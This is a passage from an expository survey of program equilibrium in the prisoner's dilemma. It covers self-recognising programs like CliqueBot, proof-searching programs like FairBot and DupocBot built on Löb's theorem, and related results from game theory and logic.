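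Gilboa's player is much like a program that has read its opponent's code, if that code is a plain table of states. Ben-Porath's player resembles a program that is still learning its opponent's strategy from moves. A clear strategy helps this second kind of player by quickly ruling out most of the alternatives, which makes its calculation much easier.

### Strategies with no computable best reply

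For every strategy that an automaton can play, some automaton plays a best reply. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Zame and Nachbar, 1996) explains that there may be no automaton that can find this reply, but a Turing machine always can. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and it can do anything an ordinary program can.

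The guarantee disappears if the strategy itself may be any computer program. Zame and Nachbar proved that in many repeated games with discounting, including the prisoner's dilemma, there are programs to which no program can play a best reply. A best reply to such a program can exist as a mathematical rule even though no program can follow it. *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) is an earlier study. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) identifies exactly which infinitely repeated two-player games have a program with no computable best reply when players care about their long-run average payoff.

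One example works for players who care only about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. The strategy relies on a numbered list of all computer programs. It cooperates as long as the opponent does, but it treats rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests. In test n, the opponent may choose either move, as long as it differs from the output of program n on input n. Program n may run for a very long time or never finish, so the strategy keeps running all the programs in the background. It defects forever if the opponent defects outside a test, or if a program's output turns out to match the opponent's move in the corresponding test.

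An opponent that never played the forbidden move in a test would average 3 points a round, because the tests are too rare to affect the average. But if the opponent is a program, another program can simulate the match and calculate the opponent's move in any test. This second program has a number on the list, say 5,000, so the opponent plays the forbidden move in test 5,000. The strategy eventually detects this and defects for the rest of the match, so the opponent averages at most 1 point a round.

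This strategy can be written as a fairly short program and published, yet no other program could play the best reply to it. It doesn't help its owner either, because it ends up defecting forever against any program. Nobody is likely to enter it in a tournament, but it shows that a rule can be short and fully visible without helping its owner or letting other programs play the best reply.

### When players prefer simpler machines

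A complicated strategy may also burden the player who uses it. Rubinstein modeled this by assuming that players have to maintain every state of their machine, even states they never use. Players care first about their average payoff over an infinite match and prefer a machine with fewer states only when the machines earn the same.

Even such a slight preference is enough to rule out a pair of tit-for-tat players as an equilibrium. They cooperate in every round, so neither machine ever enters its defecting state. Either player can remove that state, which turns tit-for-tat into always cooperating, and still average 3 points with one state instead of two. But now the other player has no reason to cooperate. If players took turns choosing their best reply, their machines would change like this:

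| Player 1 | Player 2 | Average payoffs | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Always cooperate | Tit-for-tat | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Always cooperate | Always defect | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Rubinstein's model explains why the cooperative pair is unstable, though it does not describe players changing machines in this order. The conditional response makes cooperation the best reply, but it looks useless while cooperation lasts. The same argument applies to two Grim players. Rubinstein compares their unused threats to social institutions and human abilities that decay when nobody uses them.

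A threat to defect can survive if the machine also uses its defecting state for something other than punishment. Suppose two players take turns exploiting each other. Each machine has a cooperating state, which it leaves after one round whatever happens, and a defecting state, which it leaves only when the opponent cooperates. One machine starts by defecting and the other by cooperating. If a player doesn't cooperate when its turn comes, the other keeps defecting. As long as they take turns, each machine uses both its states every two rounds. With Axelrod's payoffs, each player averages 2.5 points per round, instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation.

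Rubinstein required that neither player would want to switch machines at any point in the match, either to earn more or to earn the same with fewer states. In the prisoner's dilemma, this rules out steady cooperation and leaves only permanent defection and arrangements in which the players take turns exploiting each other, not necessarily equally often.

That conclusion depends on letting players reconsider during the match. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) studies players who choose their machines once, before the match starts. It fully describes the possible payoffs in symmetric games with two players and two moves each, under the same assumptions about average payoffs and ties. The players either mix mutual cooperation with mutual defection or exploit each other in turn, and an equilibrium with steady cooperation always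 exists. In an earlier example of Rubinstein's, both machines go through their punishment phase at the beginning and then cooperate for good. The pair fails Rubinstein's stricter test because each machine needs its punishing state for the opening but not afterward.

These results also assume that each player knows which machine it will meet. In a tournament like Axelrod's, tit-for-tat would use its defecting state because some opponents defect. Against a player that always defects, tit-for-tat averages 1 point and always cooperating averages 0. If there is any real chance of meeting such a player, this difference outweighs the infinitesimal benefit of having fewer states. A preference for simplicity therefore threatens cooperation most where everyone already cooperates, because unconditional cooperators can then replace conditional ones without anybody losing points at first.

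### What people play and what they recognize

People in laboratory experiments mostly choose strategies with one or two states. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had subjects specify what they would do after given histories of play, so the researchers did not have to infer strategies from moves alone. Always defecting, tit-for-tat and Grim together made up most of the chosen strategies, and the mix changed systematically with the parameters of the game. When later experiments let subjects choose probabilities instead of fixed moves, most did, but the same three strategies still accounted for most of the behavior.

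This helps an opponent that has to infer a strategy, because it can start with a short list of likely candidates. But people may choose simple strategies (always defecting is among the simplest) just because they are easier to think of and follow, not in order to be understood.

Dal Bó and Fréchette also tried to recover their subjects' strategies by applying statistical methods to round-by-round choices. This worked fairly well, but the results can depend heavily on which candidate strategies researchers consider. Using data from the same earlier experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated in 2012 that 55 percent of subjects played tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser estimated in 2015 that 90 percent used a single type of partly random strategy. If researchers with the full data can disagree this much, an opponent in the middle of a match may well misidentify a player's strategy.

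Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013), in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, tested recognition directly by showing 46 subjects nine histories of ten rounds each and asking them to draw the machine that had most likely produced one player's moves. The machines could have up to five states, and subjects could test a machine against the history as often as they liked before submitting. Subjects earned $2 for every round their machine got right in one randomly chosen history, and $5 more if someone else in the room had drawn exactly the same machine.

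| What the player in the history did | Familiar strategy that fits | Subjects who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated throughout | Always cooperate | 40 |
| Defected throughout | Always defect | 39 |
| Cooperated, then copied the opponent | Tit-for-tat | 23 |
| Defected, then copied the opponent | Tit-for-tat with an initial defection | 24 |
| Cooperated three times, then only defected | Count to three, then defect | 17 |

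Exactly half the subjects identified tit-for-tat, even though they could see the whole history and didn't have to choose a move, so the strategy is recognizable but hardly transparent. The two strategies that nearly everyone recognized ignore what the opponent does, and the best reply to either is to defect.

When several strategies fit a history, subjects tended to choose the harshest. In one history, the opponent cooperated four times and then defected for the rest of the match, and the player began defecting one round later. The opponent never returned to cooperating, which would have distinguished tit-for-tat from Grim, so both fit perfectly. Eighteen subjects drew Grim and twelve drew tit-for-tat. In another history, twelve subjects drew Grim even though the player's first defection came in the same round as the opponent's and so could not have been a response to it.

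The $5 bonus may have encouraged some subjects to draw whatever they thought others would find obvious. But the same mistake in a real match can lose a player many points. Suppose that an opponent has defected against tit-for-tat, faces retaliation, and concludes that it is facing Grim. The right reply to Grim at this point is to defect forever, which is worth 10 points if w is 0.9. Against tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation would earn 0 points for one round and then 3 a round, for a total of 27. The opponent benefits from tit-for-tat's forgiveness only if it expects forgiveness or tries cooperating again.

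### When clarity pays

Being easy to recognize helps a strategy if its opponent adapts to what it learns, can infer the rule in time, and finds that cooperation is the best reply. Most programs in the large tournaments don't adapt, and Grim can leave an opponent too little time to infer its rule. The third condition is easier to overlook because it depends on the match as well as the strategy. In a short match with a continuation probability of 1/2, an opponent that recognizes tit-for-tat should alternate between defection and cooperation. Being recognized then lowers tit-for-tat's expected total to about 3.3 points, from the 6 it would get if the opponent kept cooperating.

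In zero-sum games, where Axelrod thought that complexity helps, its advantage may be small. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied such games as both players' automata grow without limit. Even if the size of one player's automaton is any fixed power of the size of the other's, in the limit that player does no better per round than if the game were played once. A player gains a lasting advantage from complexity only if its automaton is vastly larger than its opponent's.

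In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the opponent must also be right to believe that the player would still retaliate. A player who has switched from tit-for-tat to always cooperating looks the same as before until somebody defects. An opponent that reads code can see the change before the first move, so a player who drops the threat can lose the other's cooperation immediately. Whether this happens depends on what the other program checks. A program that checks only whether its opponent will cooperate still cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

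## Is identical, standard code enough?

CliqueBot defects against any program that isn't an exact copy of itself, so it would defect against a player who dropped the threat to retaliate. It can do this without predicting what the other program will do. If everyone adopted one such program as a standard, their programs could identify one another before the first move with almost no computation. Standard code is therefore a strong candidate for the role that clarity plays in repeated games.

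### How CliqueBot works

In plain words, the program is:

```
read the other program's text
if it is identical to this program's text:
    return C
otherwise:
    return D
```

The first line reads the other program as text, without running it. The second compares the two programs' texts character by character. When two copies play each other, the texts match, so both return C.

Against CliqueBot, a player who submits any other program gets 0 if it cooperates or 1 if it defects, instead of 3. The player could get 5 only if the program defected while CliqueBot cooperated, but CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which also cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls a program unexploitable if no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

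CliqueBot gains nothing unless it meets a copy of itself. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament in which five CliqueBots and five DefectBots all play one another once. With Axelrod's payoffs, each DefectBot would score 9 points and each CliqueBot 17. A single CliqueBot among nine DefectBots would score 9, the same as each DefectBot. It therefore loses nothing when there are no copies of it to play, whereas the handshake strategies in repeated games lose points every time they test an opponent.

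### How a program can refer to its own text

CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison, but it can't contain a complete copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end.

Howard's solution is a program in two parts, a set of instructions and the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the other program begins with the quoted words and that the rest is those words in quotation marks. If both checks succeed, the two programs are identical. Neither program needs a quotation of the quotation, because both checks use the same quoted words.

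Howard also wrote this as a 37-line BASIC program. The first 18 lines are instructions, the next 18 repeat them as data, and the last marks the end. The program reads its data once to check the opponent's instructions, then again, with the word DATA added to each line, to check the opponent's data. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene had proved a general theorem which implies that this kind of self-reference is possible in any ordinary programming language.

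### From McAfee to Tennenholtz

The economist R. P. McAfee had already described such a program in an unpublished 1984 article. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes McAfee's version as a formula in recursion theory, the mathematics of what programs can compute. Howard learned of it only when the 1988 paper was about to go to print.

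In 1966, Anatol Rapoport, who later submitted tit-for-tat, argued that two fully rational players in the same situation should reach the same decision, so each can expect that if it cooperates, the other will too. Howard wanted to make sense of this. The argument is strange when the players are people, who may not be that similar, but it is much easier to accept for two copies of a program that makes no random choices, because both receive the same input and go through the same steps.

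Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) extended the idea from the prisoner's dilemma to other games. Its programs don't have to quote themselves, because their language has built-in names for a program's own text and for the other players' texts. Tennenholtz took the underlying idea from John von Neumann, who pointed out in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file other programs can read.

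Tennenholtz's main theorem is that a set of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. Feasible means that the players can produce the payoffs by choosing their moves, possibly at random with fixed probabilities. Individually rational means that no player gets less than the minimum the others could hold that player to. In the prisoner's dilemma this minimum is 1 point, since a player can always defect.

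The proof uses a longer program similar to CliqueBot. All the players submit the same text, which lists a part for each of them, and each program plays its part if the texts match. If one player submits a different text, the others make the moves that hold that player to the minimum. The players randomize independently, so in some games they cannot reach outcomes that require a shared coin toss. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) contrasts this with a theorem by Kalai and colleagues that allows coordinated choices.

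In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorem covers both mutual cooperation and much less equal arrangements. For example, the shared text could make player 1 cooperate half the time and player 2 always cooperate. Player 1 would then average 4 points and player 2 only 1.5. Player 2 would still have no reason to switch, because it would average at most 1 point with any other program.

### Why checking is cheap

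Comparing two texts character by character takes time at most proportional to their length, and the comparison can stop at the first difference. The reader doesn't have to understand either text, so the standard can be long and opaque. For example, a program could start with CliqueBot's comparison and, if the texts differ, continue with a million lines that nobody can follow. Two copies would still cooperate, because each finds that the texts match and never runs the other lines.

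A match doesn't show whether the standard itself cooperates. The people who propose the standard, or a reviewer whom its users trust, must establish that the program always returns a move, that it cooperates with its copies, and that other programs can't exploit it. This takes a minute for CliqueBot but may be extremely difficult for a large neural network. Later users only have to check that they have the text that was reviewed, but they all depend on the same review, so one mistake affects everybody.

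The copies must also use the same data. Howard treats any stored data that a program uses as part of the program, so two copies with different records of past opponents no longer count as identical.

### What breaks recognition

Howard points out that somebody could add a few spaces to a line of the BASIC program and make the same change in its data. The new version recognizes copies of itself but not the original, so the two defect against each other and get 1 point each. Changing a variable name or version number has the same effect.

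If the programmer forgets to change the data, the result is worse. The new version still looks for the original text, so it cooperates with the original, which finds an unfamiliar text and defects. The new version gets 0 and the original gets 5. Nakayama's *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that every program like CliqueBot has such a victim, a program that treats every opponent exactly as the original does but that the original defects against.

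Barasz and colleagues expect a population of such programs to end up in something like an "all-out war between incompatible cliques." The cost is easy to calculate for ten players who each play all the others once:

| Versions of the standard in use | Points for each player |
|---|---|
| All ten players use the same one | 27 |
| Nine use the old one, one uses a new one | 25 with the old, 9 with the new |
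| Five use one, five use another | 17 |
| Ten different versions | 9 |

Ten incompatible versions do no better than ten DefectBots. A standard is also hard to improve once players have adopted it. The first player to adopt a new version drops from 27 points to 9, even if the new version corrects a fault, and switching raises a player's score only if at least five of the other nine have already switched.

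Tennenholtz's theorem has the same weakness because its proof relies on comparing texts, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) points out. The definition of program equilibrium allows this weakness, since it requires only that no player could gain by switching programs, and adding a stray space doesn't help anyone. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld says that researchers want equilibria that survive harmless changes to the code but usually leave this requirement informal.

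### Repairing the comparison

One repair is to normalize both texts before comparing them, for instance by removing unnecessary spaces and renaming variables in a fixed way. Nakayama's mathematical version starts with an ancestor program and a fixed recipe for adding instructions that do nothing. Programs with a common ancestor are kin, and kin cooperate with each other. With two kinds of useless instruction, ten additions give 1,024 variants of the ancestor, all of which can recognize one another. The check always finishes because Nakayama numbers the programs so that no ancestor has a higher number than its descendants, which leaves only finitely many possible ancestors to try.

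Normalization can't catch every harmless rewrite, because by Rice's theorem no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) therefore uses a simplified language in which programs can set conditions on each other's behavior. Separate families of Nakayama's programs also still defect against each other.

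Normalizing too much is also dangerous. In Python, indentation determines which instructions an "if" controls, so a reader that removed all spaces might accept a program that resembles the standard but defects.

Another repair is to have a program cooperate with every program on an approved list. The designer has to be sure that each program on the list would cooperate in return, and LaVictoire and colleagues object that the designers of any two cooperating programs would still have to anticipate each other. This is manageable for a single pair, such as Howard's programs P and Q, which recognize each other but not themselves. But adding a third program to P's list changes P's text, so Q won't recognize P until somebody updates Q too.

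Lists can also serve a designer's private interests. Filan took part in a tournament on the forecasting site Manifold that let each person submit up to three programs. Filan realized afterward that the right strategy was to submit two programs that cooperated with the third and defected against everyone else's.

A shared library would need less rewriting. Howard suggests comparing only the subroutine that each program uses for the prisoner's dilemma. The rest of each program could then differ, and could even keep records of earlier games as long as the subroutine didn't use them. A public registry could store the approved subroutines and give every version its own name. Its maintainers would analyze each subroutine once, and players would only need to agree on a name.

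However, a program could contain the approved subroutine and never use it, or use it and then reverse its answer. Howard mentions a similar problem in biology, the green-beard effect, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others with that label. A mutant with the label but without the helpfulness can exploit them. CliqueBot is safe from such impostors because its label is the whole program. Programs that compare only a subroutine are vulnerable to them, unless whoever runs the game ensures that the registered subroutine alone determines the move.

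### Agreeing on a text

Tit-for-tat doesn't need a registry of standard code, because an opponent sees the same moves whether it is written in Fortran or Python. In Axelrod's first tournament, Leslie Downing's program learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat even though it contained no description of that strategy. CliqueBot would have defected against every entry in that tournament except a copy of itself. But it recognizes a copy immediately and with certainty, while people often fail to recognize tit-for-tat even after ten rounds.

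CliqueBot's code is easy to understand, but it cooperates only with a program that has the same text. The designers, before the game, therefore have to do the adapting that Axelrod had in mind. Oesterheld imagines one designer proposing a program and asking the other to submit it too. That is easy if they can talk, but much harder if they write complicated programs independently and at different times. Programs such as FairBot, which look for a proof that the other program will cooperate, don't need this agreement because they can recognize cooperative programs with different texts.

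Even designers who can talk to each other may want different standards. One might propose a program that gives both players 3 points, while the other insists on one that gives its own side 4 and the opponent 1.5. If each submits its own proposal, the programs' code won't match, so both will defect and each player will get 1 point.

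## What makes a program's cooperation easy or hard to prove?

Unlike CliqueBot, a program that looks for a proof of its opponent's cooperation doesn't require the players to agree on the same code. But it cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation it can prove. This is often easier when the opponent's code is short, though for some programs of only a few lines nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists.

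### Programs that look for a proof

FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues studied, follows this rule:

```
FairBot, reading the other program:
    if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with FairBot:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

A proof here is a text in which every step follows from earlier steps or from a fixed list of axioms. Barasz and colleagues use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Since the text of any program can be read as a long number, a statement about what the program does can be written as a statement of arithmetic.

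FairBot's search has no limit, so if no proof exists, it goes on forever. In the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Andrew Critch complained that agents of this kind are not really algorithms. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", always halts because it considers only proofs up to a fixed length, its proof budget k:

```
DupocBot(k), reading the other program:
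    for every text of at most k characters:
        if the text proves that the other program cooperates with DupocBot(k):
            return C
    return D
```

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects against it.

DupocBot cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates too. With a large enough budget, it cooperates with CooperateBot, because it is easy to prove that a program which only returns C will return C. If the axioms are true, no false statement can be proved, so DupocBot defects against DefectBot and no program can exploit it.

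The budget matters even in simple cases. Critch and colleagues point out that a CupodBot with a budget of 10 characters cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0 points, because proving that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 characters. With a budget of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot has more than enough room for the proof and defects.

### Why DupocBot cooperates with itself

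When DupocBot plays a copy of itself, each program cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. This seems to require an endless chain, in which program 1 must prove that program 2 proves that program 1 proves something, and so on. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what would happen. After discussing it in small groups for five minutes, around 95 percent guessed that the proof search would run out and both programs would defect.

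In fact both cooperate if k is large enough. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It says that if a set of axioms including Peano Arithmetic can prove, for some statement, "if this statement has a proof, then it is true," then the axioms can prove the statement itself. The axioms therefore prove "if it has a proof, it is true" only for statements that they prove anyway. This is surprising because proofs are supposed to guarantee truth, so one might expect the axioms to prove it for every statement.

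If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a proof, two FairBots will each find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. This implication is easy to prove from their code, so by Löb's theorem the statement itself has a proof, and both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to show this, in an unpublished draft.

The proof of Löb's theorem explains how the programs escape the endless chain. For this case it goes as follows:

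1. Write a sentence that amounts to "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for writing sentences that refer to themselves, much as Howard's program refers to its own text. Call the sentence Ψ.
2. Suppose that Ψ has a proof. One can check that proof line by line and write out the check as another proof, which establishes that Ψ has a proof. Together with Ψ, this gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
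3. The programs' code guarantees that if there is a proof that both cooperate, they do. Combined with step 2, this means that if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. But that is just what Ψ states, so the argument up to this point is a proof of Ψ.
4. Write out the check of this proof as well. It establishes that Ψ has a proof, and by Ψ, both programs cooperate. Each program can now find a complete proof that the other one cooperates.

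None of these steps assumes that the programs cooperate. They use only the fact that a proof of cooperation would make them do so.

The same argument doesn't work equally well for defection, because DupocBot doesn't act on proofs of defection. CupodBot does, so two CupodBots with large budgets prove that they will defect, and get 1 point each. This happens even though CupodBot looks like the more generous program, since it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

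The argument also works for programs in different languages, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that the programs can even use different axioms, including some that contradict each other, if they share a suitable core.

### How large the budget has to be

Löb's original theorem does not cover DupocBot, because DupocBot searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Critch's post explains the problem using a FairBot that searches up to 10¹⁰⁰ characters. One can show from the code that this program would cooperate if there were a proof of cooperation within the limit. Löb's theorem requires showing the same for proofs of any length, but a longer proof would not make the program cooperate, because the program would never reach it.

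Critch published a bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2019. It applies to a statement that depends on a number k, such as "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy." Suppose one can prove that, for every sufficiently large k, the statement is true if it has a proof of at most k characters. Then the statement does have such a proof for every k above some threshold. DupocBot's code satisfies the condition, so it cooperates with its copy when k is above the threshold.

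The proof fits within the budget of k characters because its length grows much more slowly than k. It has to mention k, which is part of the programs' code, but even a budget of a trillion characters takes only 13 digits to write.

The argument also depends on how much longer the written-out check of a proof is than the proof itself, as in steps 2 and 4. Critch and colleagues assume that the check is longer by at most some fixed factor. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker limit for a specific set of axioms, under which the check's length grows no faster than about the 16th power of the proof's length. This is still enough, because the check applies only to proofs whose length is at most some power of the logarithm of k.

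Neither result gives a usable number for the threshold, which could be enormous. For example, (log₂ k)¹⁶ stays larger than k until k is above 10³².

Finding the proof is harder still. The version of DupocBot in Critch and colleagues' paper tries all texts in alphabetical order, using 100 different characters, so there are 10¹⁰⁰ texts of length 50 alone. Unless the proof comes very early in that order, the program needs a much better search method. Duclaux and colleagues work out what the programs would do by proving theorems about them, without running the searches.

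### Cooperators that DupocBot cannot read

Critch and colleagues argue that DupocBot rewards "legible cooperation", meaning cooperation that the opponent makes easy to verify. An opponent made of tangled code may be certain to cooperate, but if no proof of this fits within k characters, DupocBot defects. With Axelrod's payoffs, the possible results are:

| Opponent | DupocBot's points | Opponent's points |
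|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, and a proof fits within k | 3 | 3 |
| Always cooperates, but no proof fits within k | 5 | 0 |
| Would cooperate if DupocBot did, but no proof fits within k | 1 | 1 |
| Defects | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, only one side has a strong incentive to write readable code. An opponent that always cooperates gains 3 points when its code is readable, while DupocBot loses 2, so DupocBot's owner has no reason to raise the budget to understand such opponents. In the third row, both sides lose from the misunderstanding, so both would gain from clearer code or a larger budget.

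DupocBot's decision depends on the length of the shortest proof that its opponent cooperates, whether or not anybody knows that proof. For example, take the short program that searches for three integers whose cubes add up to 42. Mathematicians found such integers in 2019, and those integers provide a short proof that the program cooperates. DupocBot would therefore have cooperated with it even in 2018, given a moderate budget and an impossibly fast computer.

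Critch and colleagues also note that DupocBot cooperates with programs that themselves reward legible cooperation. They suggest this could have a powerful effect on a population, since programs would benefit both from being easy to verify and from rewarding others for it. But they don't prove that a population of such programs would evolve, and they list the conditions for it as an open problem.

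### PrudentBot and stronger axioms

FairBot and DupocBot get 3 points against CooperateBot, although they could defect and get 5. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case while still cooperating with itself and with FairBot:

```
PrudentBot, reading the other program:
    if there is a proof that the other program cooperates with PrudentBot
    and a proof, from stronger axioms, that it defects against DefectBot:
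        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes it, but proving this requires more than Peano Arithmetic. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If the axioms of Peano Arithmetic contradicted one another, they would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that FairBot defects therefore requires proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

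The stronger axioms, which Barasz and colleagues call PA+1, are those of Peano Arithmetic (PA) and the additional axiom that PA contains no contradiction. PA+2 adds that PA+1 contains none either, and so on. Different facts about a program's behavior need different levels:

| Fact | Axioms that prove it |
|---|---|
| DefectBot defects against every program | PA |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
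| PrudentBot defects against DefectBot | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot | PA+2 |

The last row needs PA+2 because the proof has to show that PrudentBot's second search, which uses PA+1, fails against CooperateBot. Showing this requires assuming that PA+1 is consistent. PrudentBot's code is only one condition longer than FairBot's, but verifying how it treats CooperateBot requires an extra axiom.

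Only failed searches cause difficulty. A proof that a search succeeds need only present what the search finds, and PA can check a proof from PA+1 like any other text. When two PrudentBots meet, PA can therefore confirm that each passes the second test, and the argument from Löb's theorem establishes that each passes the first. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would no longer cooperate with its own copies.

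PrudentBot, like FairBot, searches for proofs without a limit. Barasz and colleagues assumed that their results would carry over to programs with a limited budget. Critch and colleagues were less sure, and asked whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. Such a program would have to prove within its own budget that a search fails, and stronger axioms do not obviously make that proof short enough.

### DupocBot against CupodBot

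Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. The two programs are identical except that C and D are swapped, but their proof checker might still treat the two letters differently, so this symmetry did not settle the question.

Duclaux and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. It consists of Peano Arithmetic, a symbol for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

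DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Swapping the two programs and the two actions turns each statement into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, which is impossible because no program can exploit DupocBot. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

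This holds for every budget, as long as both programs have the same one. CupodBot cooperates, but DupocBot never finds a proof that it does. With Axelrod's payoffs, CupodBot gets 0 points and DupocBot gets 5. The theorem applies only to this proof system, and in another the two actions might not be interchangeable in the same way.

Such arguments are easy to get wrong, so Duclaux and colleagues formalized theirs in Lean. The formalization is about 159,000 lines long, and language models wrote most of it over two months. Readers don't have to trust the models, because Lean's kernel checks every proof, but they do have to accept the ten definitions on which the results rest and an existing library of logic. About 96,000 of the lines are there just to prove that the proof system can check its own proofs using limited resources.

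The work also corrected a mistake by Critch and colleagues about DIMCID, a program that defects if it finds a proof that "if DIMCID cooperates, the other program defects." They had asked, as an easy exercise, what happens when DIMCID plays CooperateBot, and answered that both cooperate. DIMCID actually defects against every program if its proof-search budget is large enough.

This happens because logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. If DIMCID finds its proof, it defects, which makes "DIMCID cooperates" false and the whole conditional true, whatever the other program does. The conditional therefore has the form that the bounded version of Löb's theorem requires, so DIMCID finds the proof. Three experts in the field misread DIMCID's rule, even though it can be stated in one sentence.

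### When cooperation depends on a failed search

CupodTrollBot, which Duclaux and colleagues use as a test case, also has a very short rule:

```
CupodTrollBot(k), reading the other program:
    if a text of at most k characters proves that the other program is CupodBot(k):
        return D
    otherwise:
        return C
```

CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot, because DupocBot is a different program from CupodBot and there is no proof that they are the same. A person can see this in seconds. But DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. Such a proof has to show that CupodTrollBot's own search, which covers every text of up to k characters, finds no proof that DupocBot and CupodBot are the same.

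One way to prove this is to check that each of those texts fails, but that proof would be vastly longer than k characters. A shorter way is to reason about contradictions. It is easy to prove that DupocBot and CupodBot are different programs, so a proof that they are the same would mean that the axioms contradict each other. If one could show that no contradiction has a proof of up to about k characters, it would follow that CupodTrollBot's search fails.

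The axioms can prove that they yield no contradiction within any particular length, since only finitely many texts are involved, but they cannot prove their consistency in general. Nobody knows how long the shortest such proof is for a given length n. Logicians have shown that it must be at least some small power of n, so it could still be much shorter than n. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if DupocBot finds its proof about CupodTrollBot, then the axioms can rule out contradictions of length about k in a proof of about k characters. As far as the researchers know, it is an open problem whether the axioms can do that.

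Nobody knows whether DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot. If a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates fits within DupocBot's budget, both programs cooperate. If the shortest proof is even slightly too long, DupocBot defects and exploits CupodTrollBot.

No general method can prove within k characters that a search for proofs of up to k characters fails. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so its search fails and it defects. If such a failure could always be proved within k characters, there would be a proof of at most k characters that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot's search would have found it.

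This rules out a general method but doesn't settle CupodTrollBot's case, because its search might be easier to reason about than AntiBot's. Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs and settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings, including each program paired with itself. The other nine depend on open problems of this kind.

CupodTrollBot's author could avoid the difficulty by having the program compare the other program's text directly with CupodBot's, as CliqueBot does with its own text. A proof of cooperation would then only need to identify one character where the texts differ. The program would behave in the same way (for large k) and be about as long, but DupocBot could verify its cooperation. The rule is simple, but using a proof search to apply it makes the result very hard to prove.

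The same open problem affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that runs both tests with budget k. To cooperate with DupocBot, it has to prove within that budget that DupocBot's search fails against DefectBot. If proofs of such failures fit within the budget, the bounded PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies. If they don't, the second test makes it defect against both, even though the test was meant to protect cooperation.

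### Which programs survive together

To see which programs players would choose, Duclaux and colleagues analyzed a library of eight. Besides CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, it includes four programs that run the other program against a test opponent:

- TitForTatBot does to the other program what the other program does to CooperateBot.
- DBot does the opposite of what the other program does to DefectBot.
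- OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- EBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest if they cooperate with CooperateBot or with another test program that mirrors its opponent.

In this analysis, each player earns 2 points if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player loses 1. The outcomes of two pairings depend on whether proofs that a search failed fit within the budget. The main results hold under the assumption that they do not.

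Players can choose programs at random with fixed probabilities, so there are infinitely many equilibria. All of them are blends of 21 "extreme" equilibria, which fall into three groups:

| Result | Extreme equilibria | Programs that each player uses |
|---|---|---|
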